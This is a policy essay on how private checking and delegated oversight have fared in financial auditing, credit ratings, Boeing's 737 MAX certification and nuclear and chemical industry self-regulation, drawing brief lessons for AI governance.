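In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026. He is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

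The board's 2026 budget was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, with staff due to fall from 864 to 817 and the chair's pay cut by 52%, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The statement adds that the board was already spending less than its 2025 budget allowed, so the actual drop in spending was nearer 4%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement, along with a plan to overhaul inspections. SEC chair Paul Atkins has called the board's mission "crucial", CFO Dive reported.

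These cuts leave most of the inspectorate in place, but some policy changes may matter more. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

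That month the board also published the 2025 inspection results, which showed that the Big Four's deficiency rate had fallen to 8%. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its fall from 28% to 5%. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing explains all of it. Kramer puts the odds of the Big Four's improvement arising by chance at 1 in 14,000 in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The previous year's four reports all bore the same date, but the 2025 inspection reports were spread over nine weeks, and EY's came last. Kramer suspects that some firms may have persuaded the new board, or the SEC, to remove findings the inspectors had proposed.

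Kramer admits that this is speculation. The 1-in-14,000 figure rules out luck, but the drop could reflect better audits, softer inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less unusual than a comparison with 2023 suggests. Preliminary findings were also pointing to an improvement in 2025, before Logothetis arrived. But the law keeps draft reports and the firms' objections secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell because the inspectorate succeeded or because it was captured.

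### Credit ratings and competition for clients

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds.

The two agencies switched a few years apart, which gave Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) an unusual chance to isolate the effect of who pays. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P switched in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer. This is clearer evidence on the effect of payment alone than the Gujarat trial could provide, but it shows only that ratings rose, which doesn't necessarily mean they became less accurate.

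The arrangement did much more damage in mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the pool in layers, with the lowest layers taking the first losses. The top layer could earn the best rating, AAA, if the layers beneath it were thick enough. A bank could show a planned deal to several agencies and hire one that required the thinnest lower layers. A handful of banks brought so many deals that losing one bank's business would hurt an agency's revenue. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006.

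Another cause, besides fees, was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Many investors with no conflict of interest made the same error. But people inside the industry recognised that incentives were a problem. In October 2007 the chief executive of Moody's told its board that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", in a passage that Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes at length. Issuers wanted high ratings, and investors didn't want downgrades of bonds they already held.

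Competition could improve ratings, since a careless agency could lose business to a better one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this on ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P had long shared that market when a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how the two older agencies behaved where they faced more competition and where they faced less.

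As Fitch's share of the market grew, the older agencies' ratings rose. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default, and were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, which reflect the market's own view of the risk. If ratings had risen only because companies had become safer, they should have predicted defaults as well as before. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect from a good reputation, so it has less reason to protect that reputation.

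The finding is disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were going to rise anyway. When Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) allowed for hidden differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Together, the two studies still undermine the hope that competition improves quality by itself. When companies choose who rates them, agencies have a reason to compete by being lenient, and auditors would have the same reason if AI developers could choose among them.

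### Can reputation and lawsuits do the job instead?

Defenders of private checking reply that auditors and rating agencies depend on their reputations. An auditor with thousands of clients would be foolish to ruin its reputation by approving one client's false accounts, and investors can sue if it does. Andersen's collapse shows that the penalty can be as severe as any a regulator could impose.

But Andersen faced that penalty all along, and it didn't stop the partners who handled Enron. They gained directly from keeping the client, while the harm from a scandal fell on 85,000 people. Reputation also deters bad work only if customers punish it when they hear about it. According to research that DeFond and Lennox cite, American auditors lose no significant market share after a bad inspection report. Some of their clients may even prefer a lenient auditor. Moody's, S&P and Fitch also still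 dominate the credit rating market, even after the 2008 financial crisis.

The rating agencies settled government claims over their ratings of mortgage securities only years after the 2008 financial crisis. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. For years the agencies had argued in court that a rating is an opinion, which American law protects as free speech. Auditors have less protection and pay large settlements, so liability probably deters them more.

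The state is also limited in how severely it can punish a firm it can't replace. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of an indictment that might have destroyed the firm and left only three big auditors. The broadcasting regulator faced the same problem. The PCAOB can impose smaller penalties, which are easier to use, and its inspections put pressure on individual auditors whom a threat to the whole firm may not influence. DeFond and Lennox note that bad findings hurt the pay and promotion prospects of the auditors responsible, even when the firm keeps all its clients.

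## Boeing and the FAA: a regulator that delegates certification to the manufacturer

When Boeing designs an airliner, its own employees do most of the checking on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas a financial auditor works for a different firm from the one it audits. This kind of delegation has a long safety record, and Anthropic has called for an AI regulator modelled on the FAA. But it also let through a design flaw in the 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

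### How a Boeing employee acts for the FAA

The FAA certifies aircraft in two stages. A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate then confirms that each finished aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. The law lets the agency delegate work at both stages to qualified people in the private sector.

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf. Many worked for manufacturers, but they dealt directly with a contact at the agency. A 2005 rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets the FAA authorise a company to pick and manage the employees who act for the agency. Boeing has about 1,500 of these delegates and pays their salaries. They run tests, review documents and decide whether parts of a design meet the FAA's rules.

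The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep whatever was new or critical to safety, but in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes that figure from the Transportation Department's inspector general. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. It is harsher on Boeing and the FAA than the other official reviews, but it draws on internal emails that Boeing had to hand over.

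### How MCAS got through

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

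Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, instead of 0.6 degrees.

In both crashes a faulty sensor made MCAS activate when it shouldn't have. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to bring it back up. The crew flying the same aircraft the day before had survived the same fault because a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out which switches to turn off.

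People at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem years earlier. The table shows how much of this reached the FAA, according to the House committee.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could establish, though at least four delegates knew |
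| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training | A delegate approved the plan, and the committee found no sign that the delegate told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Programme leaders approved the more powerful version | Hours later Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about the change |
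| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discounted | The delegate didn't pass the concerns on |

Boeing kept the simulator result to itself, and nothing required it to share internal tests of this kind. The committee couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual.

The FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the agency had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. A former head of the US accident investigation board chaired the team, which had members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team's report, shows where an outside check could have caught the fault.

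Boeing last updated its safety assessment of MCAS for revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the aircraft entered service with revision E. Boeing didn't update the assessment because it considered high speed the more critical case. The simplest check would have been to compare the revision numbers in the two documents and ask why the assessment was two revisions behind, which a reviewer could have done without being an expert in aerodynamics.

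Testing Boeing's assumptions about pilots would have been another check. Boeing assumed that a crew would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds, and that repeated false activations would be no worse than one because the pilots would correct each in turn. But a faulty sensor also set off several other alarms at the same time, and nobody had measured how well a crew could cope with the combination. The European regulator had recommended that Boeing hand over its analysis of how failures combine, but Boeing kept the analysis internal and hadn't updated it to include MCAS.

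The FAA could have done these checks itself. It originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated them to Boeing. Across the whole project, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The team made this judgement in hindsight, but its members included FAA staff.

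### Too few experts, too little information or too much pressure?

The three common explanations for the FAA's failure call for different remedies. If the agency lacked expertise, it should hire engineers. If it lacked information, the law should force manufacturers to disclose more. If Boeing's pressure was to blame, neither remedy would help much without protections for the people doing the checking.

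The FAA was short of experts. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff. Of these, 24 were engineers, or about one for every 62 delegates, and only six were senior engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes, and some of them were new to the job. The whole certification service had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, and the most dangerous assumptions about MCAS were in this field. One FAA employee said in a survey that dealing with Boeing was like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded only that the shortage "may have contributed".

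The evidence that the FAA lacked information is more direct. Boeing described MCAS in fragments across several documents, and the review team concluded that FAA engineers couldn't have learned from them how the system worked or how far it could move the stabiliser. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in a $2.5 billion settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A jury later acquitted the only one of them who stood trial. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

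But Boeing hadn't kept the redesign from everyone at the FAA. The inspector general reported in 2020 that the agency's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version, while key certification engineers and the people deciding on pilot training did not. The information didn't reach anyone at the agency who saw that it mattered, and a rule requiring more disclosure wouldn't have fixed that by itself.

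Commercial pressure helps explain why Boeing played MCAS down. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so a training requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Delegates also reported pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

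The evidence that Boeing put pressure on the FAA is weaker for MCAS than for other systems. The House committee documented FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, but those cases concerned a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In the FAA's survey of its safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, and dissatisfied employees may have been more likely to do so. The committee concluded that Boeing had captured the agency, but for MCAS most of the damage came earlier, when Boeing's delegates did not tell the FAA about their doubts.

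Boeing's procedures told delegates to try to settle concerns within the company's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit first. Delegates could contact the FAA to clarify a technical method, but had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The FAA had partly wanted this buffer because it reduced the number of questions its overstretched engineers had to answer. The agency's shortage of experts therefore further limited the information it received.

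Even when the FAA knew of the danger, it did not ground the 737 MAX until after the second crash. After the first, the Lion Air crash, it told airlines how pilots should respond to a runaway stabiliser. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, because it believed the warning to pilots would limit the risk. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

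### What the 2020 reform changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept the ODA system but changed who controls the delegates and what information the FAA can see.

The FAA must now approve each delegate that a maker of large airliners selects, and appoint advisers whom delegates can approach directly. A manager who interferes with a delegate's work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, as MCAS could. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has checked the assessment's assumptions about how people will react.

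These provisions address information and pressure more than they address expertise, which depends on whether the FAA can recruit. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's (DOT) Office of Inspector General found that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The office also doubted that the FAA's oversight could spot the next serious risk at Boeing. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

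The Act also set up an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA had made retaliation against delegates harder, but still possible. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. It alleged that, around the time of the panel's report, a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, after the delegate had found that the aircraft didn't comply.

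### The door plug and the production cap

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an extra exit. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, but nobody recorded this, so no inspector knew to check the work.

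The FAA's own inspectors, rather than Boeing's delegates, had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, because the FAA had taken this power away from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019. Using government inspectors did not reveal the bolts missing behind an interior panel. The investigators put most of the blame on Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers, but also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with recording removed parts.

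The FAA then audited Boeing's production for six weeks. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed seven of 13, according to a New York Times report based on the FAA's findings. Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told the Senate that the agency's approach had been "too hands-off", with too much attention to paperwork and too little to inspection. The inspector general had made a similar criticism in 2015, three years before the first crash.

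The FAA's earlier penalties had been too small to matter. In 2015 the agency settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company didn't improve. Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion. When the company missed some of its commitments, the FAA waited until 2021 to collect $5.4 million.

After the door plug failure, the FAA capped Boeing's production of 737 MAX jets at 38 a month. Airlines pay most of the price on delivery, so limiting output delays revenue. If an aircraft sells for about $50 million, making one fewer each month delays $600 million in sales a year. In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the cap falls between a fine and a grounding. The FAA could also reward Boeing for improving by raising the cap in steps. By summer 2026, it had reached 47 a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

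The effect of the cap is hard to judge. Quality problems and a strike kept Boeing below 38 planes a month for most of 2024, so the cap only began to limit production in 2025. Until then, it mainly stopped Boeing from planning a faster increase.

### What Boeing has regained

Boeing lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when the FAA cited continuing problems with production quality. But it kept its overall ODA throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three more years in 2025.

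In September 2025 the FAA began to return this power by letting Boeing and government inspectors issue the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 it let Boeing certify every aircraft of both models, after what *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes as an eight-month safety review. Funk reports that the agency did this because Boeing and the government inspectors were reaching similar findings.

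Having Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors certify aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible trial, and few regulators run one before they delegate. It was a weaker test than Gujarat's surprise rechecks, because the two groups certified different aircraft and Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the results. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford argued that inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. That is a reasonable use of their time after the door plug failure, since the bolts are still visible before the interior panels go on.

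### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to one of the best safety records of any industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted in 2019 that American airlines had lost only one passenger to an accident in more than ten years. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the review team wrote that a high level of delegation isn't dangerous in itself if the regulator stays involved. A manufacturer's engineers also know the product better than any outsider could.

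Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all certification work in government would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's practice, so the estimate may be high, but even a fraction of it would be a large expansion. The government would also be competing with Boeing for the same engineers.

The safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. Better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation made flying safer over the same years, and nobody can separate their effects from that of delegation. Many of the airliners in service had also been certified under the older system, in which the FAA appointed each delegate itself. A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide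 as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. The House committee examined two airliners from the ODA years, the 787 and the 737 MAX. Both were grounded for a time, although the committee accepted that the ODA wasn't to blame for all their problems.

### Knowing what to ask

To delegate a task safely, a regulator needs the expertise to judge how risky it is. The FAA's policy was to assess new features itself. But Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. To disagree, an FAA engineer would have needed to know that the airliner's version relied on different inputs and had much more power over the stabiliser.

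Delegation can also reduce this expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the 737 MAX because they had been so little involved in the work. It recommended that the FAA have enough experienced staff that it would never have to delegate a task only because it was short of people. That would take far fewer than the 10,000 in Elwell's estimate, though neither the review team nor the FAA calculated the number.

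After the crashes, the FAA set up an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to examine the new version of MCAS, as its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. Experts able to question the design existed outside Boeing, but the FAA had brought in nobody like them while the original design was still on paper and cheap to change.

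## Nuclear plants and chemical makers: industry self-regulation with and without a backstop

The engineers best able to question a company's work often have jobs at another company in the same industry. Since 1979, American nuclear operators have used such people to inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the operators own and fund. The chemical industry set up its own safety programme, Responsible Care, ten years later, but at first nobody outside a member company checked whether the company followed the rules. Companies in both industries set up these programmes because they feared that one company's accident would ruin everyone's reputation. The industries differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a regulatory backstop.

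### Why one accident hurts every operator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident killed nobody, but the reaction to it kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied nuclear power as a model for offshore drilling. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that President Carter's inquiry recommended a safety body run by the industry. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

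The nuclear industry's motive for self-regulation gets its usual name from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The owner of the best plant is a hostage to the owner of the worst because voters and politicians won't distinguish between them after a meltdown.

The law adds a financial stake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that each plant's owner must buy $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public, and that the total pool is more than $16 billion. Most of the pool is money that owners would have to pay in after an accident, even one at somebody else's plant, at roughly $160 million per reactor. In an essay on AI liability, Reddy argues that this arrangement gave every operator a reason to watch the others.

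### How INPO inspects a plant

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026. INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States. Dues cover most of its budget of about $110 million, and each member's dues depend on how many sites and reactors it has. A plant therefore can't choose a more lenient inspector or negotiate the fee.

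About every two years, INPO staff and employees on loan from other utilities visit each plant. They watch the operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond federal rules. The team then briefs the utility's chief executive, and INPO sends a written report with a numerical grade.

The grades are not public, but they have consequences inside the industry. In a closed session at an annual conference, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. INPO also sends its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, and its findings affect what each member pays in premiums. If a utility still won't act, INPO's head can go to the utility's board and eventually suspend the utility's membership.

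The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. INPO's policy is to let a utility report its own breaches of federal rules to the NRC, and to make sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't. The NRC relies on INPO for some operating data and, in practice, to do much of the checking of training programmes. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

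Inspections this intrusive depend on secrecy. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only because they trust it to keep what they say private. But the secrecy also prevents the public from checking how good the inspections are.

### Peach Bottom: two years of warnings

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter to its board. The utility's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

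| Date | What INPO did | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Told the chief executive that performance was declining | |
| January 1986 | Gave the plant its lowest grade, 5 | |
| June 1986 | | Criticised the managers, and asked to meet the chief executive |
| November 1986 | Raised the grade to 4 after some improvement | Its chairman met the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Ordered the plant to shut after reports of operators asleep on duty |
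| September 1987 | Lowered the grade to 5 again | Rejected the utility's account of the problem at a public meeting |
| January 1988 | Asked the utility to show Pate's letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC | |

INPO often gets credit for calling in the regulator when a member resists, but it brought its letter about Peach Bottom to the NRC's attention only nine months after the plant was shut down. The utility was then still blaming the operators for failures that INPO traced to head office. Six engineers from General Electric, hired by the utility to make the control room more professional, had earlier told its managers what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. King and Lenox give a different sequence in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), writing that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessments, and that the NRC then inspected and in one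 case ordered a shutdown.

The case is better evidence for the backstop than for peer pressure. INPO had warned the utility's leaders for more than two years without result, and it had just raised the plant's grade. According to the utility's later interviews, operators at the time were playing video games on duty, and on one occasion everyone in the control room was asleep. A scheduled inspection is a poor way to catch this, because operators presumably stay awake while a visiting team is watching.

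Private warnings from the NRC hadn't worked either. The reactors stayed shut for two years. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) describes the penalties that the agency's staff proposed against individual operators as well as the company. INPO's detailed knowledge became more useful once the utility needed permission to restart. Pate told the board that moving the same managers into new posts wouldn't fix the plant, and that punishing only the operators would make them scapegoats. The chief executive and Austin both left the company that year.

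### Safer plants, but no comparison group

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have usually produced about 90% since the early 2000s. INPO reports that radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents are both near their lowest levels ever. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO is struggling to meet its target of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

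Rees thought INPO deserved much of the credit for the improvement. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But every operator belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also rewrote its rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and stationed more of its own inspectors at plants. Owners closed some of the worst reactors, which raised the average performance of the rest. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, so owners could earn more by keeping their reactors running.

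The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Even if the risk were one meltdown in 1,500 reactor-years, the industry would have about a 5% chance of having no meltdown in that period. With about 95 reactors in service, that risk would mean a meltdown every 16 years on average.

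### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that, over a period of years, acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a metal lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

The NRC had rated the plant in its top category just before the discovery, according to the consultancy StoneTurn (2011). INPO's inspection teams had not stopped the corrosion either. Because INPO keeps its grades confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had judged the plant more harshly than the NRC had.

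A second checker adds much less protection when it relies on the same information as the first. Suppose each checker misses a fifth of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of these faults (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If both rely on the plant's own records, a false record can mislead them both, and they could both miss as many as 20%. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the reactor lid, and in 2006 agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

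The NRC nearly found the hole earlier. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the lid and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The agency instead accepted a shutdown in mid-February 2002. StoneTurn cites the NRC's inspector general, who concluded that the cost of a shutdown could influence headquarters staff. The NRC had ample legal power to act, but closing a plant is among the most severe sanctions in the enforcement pyramid, the ones regulators are most reluctant to use.

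INPO responded by paying more attention to management and attitudes. It issued *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* in 2004, and its teams now review safety culture throughout each evaluation. This addresses the habits that let a leak go uninvestigated for years, but someone still has to inspect the lid.

The NRC now plans to inspect plants less. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended the plan partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, so the agency is relaxing its oversight partly because it trusts the industry to check itself. The NRC's own position has also weakened. Experts at a February 2026 roundtable discussed developments that had challenged its independence, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026).

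Some new companies are staying out of INPO. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, and Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said INPO had little contact with some designers, many of them working on very small reactors. Fear of a shared disaster seems to motivate new entrants less than companies that remember one.

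### Responsible Care: the same fear without inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's polls found that most people didn't distinguish between companies. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

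| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | Detailed criteria for running a plant | More than 100 management practices, with each company setting its own pollution targets |
| Who checks | Teams from INPO and other utilities | The company itself, once a year |
| What a poor performer faces | A bad ranking, costlier insurance and a confrontation with its board | Pressure from other members and offers of help |
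| The regulator's part | The NRC can close the plant | No agency enforced the programme's codes |

The association could expel a company, but by 2000 it had expelled none for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, because it often limits how far rival companies can punish one another.

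King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution anyway. They used the emissions data that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency to follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

Adding up pounds of emissions would treat war gases and food colouring alike, so they weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was:

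E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₂₄₆e₂₄₆

Here e is how many pounds of a chemical the plant released in a year. The weight w is 1 divided by the spill size, in pounds, that triggers emergency reporting for that chemical. A pound of arsenic therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's total from its number of employees and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual total was above or below the prediction.

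Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. They then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. In a second test, which mainly compared companies before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so that test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox concluded that the programme hadn't made members improve faster, but were more cautious about saying that it had slowed them down.

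The pattern is similar for total emissions. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. Members may have had less room to improve if they had already been reporting their emissions more fully. The study also didn't cover explosions or worker injuries, which the codes were also meant to prevent. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so slower progress by members doesn't mean that they were polluting more.

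Two features of the programme could explain the result. A polluter that joined got the same badge as a clean company, which made it harder for outsiders to single it out. The members also shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion without changing the plants. INPO's members share a reputation too, but INPO stays out of lobbying and publicity for nuclear power. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for drilling while lobbying against regulation, and an industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator".

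King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since written that the research helped bring about reform and that successful programmes often use outside checkers. But the study's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification cut pollution. The Gujarat trial suggests that the effect of certification would depend partly on whether members could choose a lenient certifier.

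### Would an INPO for AI work?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that compare AI with nuclear technology, though many concern weapons and treaties rather than nuclear power. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines industry safety bodies in nuclear power and aviation. It concludes that voluntary initiatives could play an important part in AI safety, and makes recommendations to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers cooperate on safety. RAND's possible models for AI include an industry consortium that certifies companies' security.

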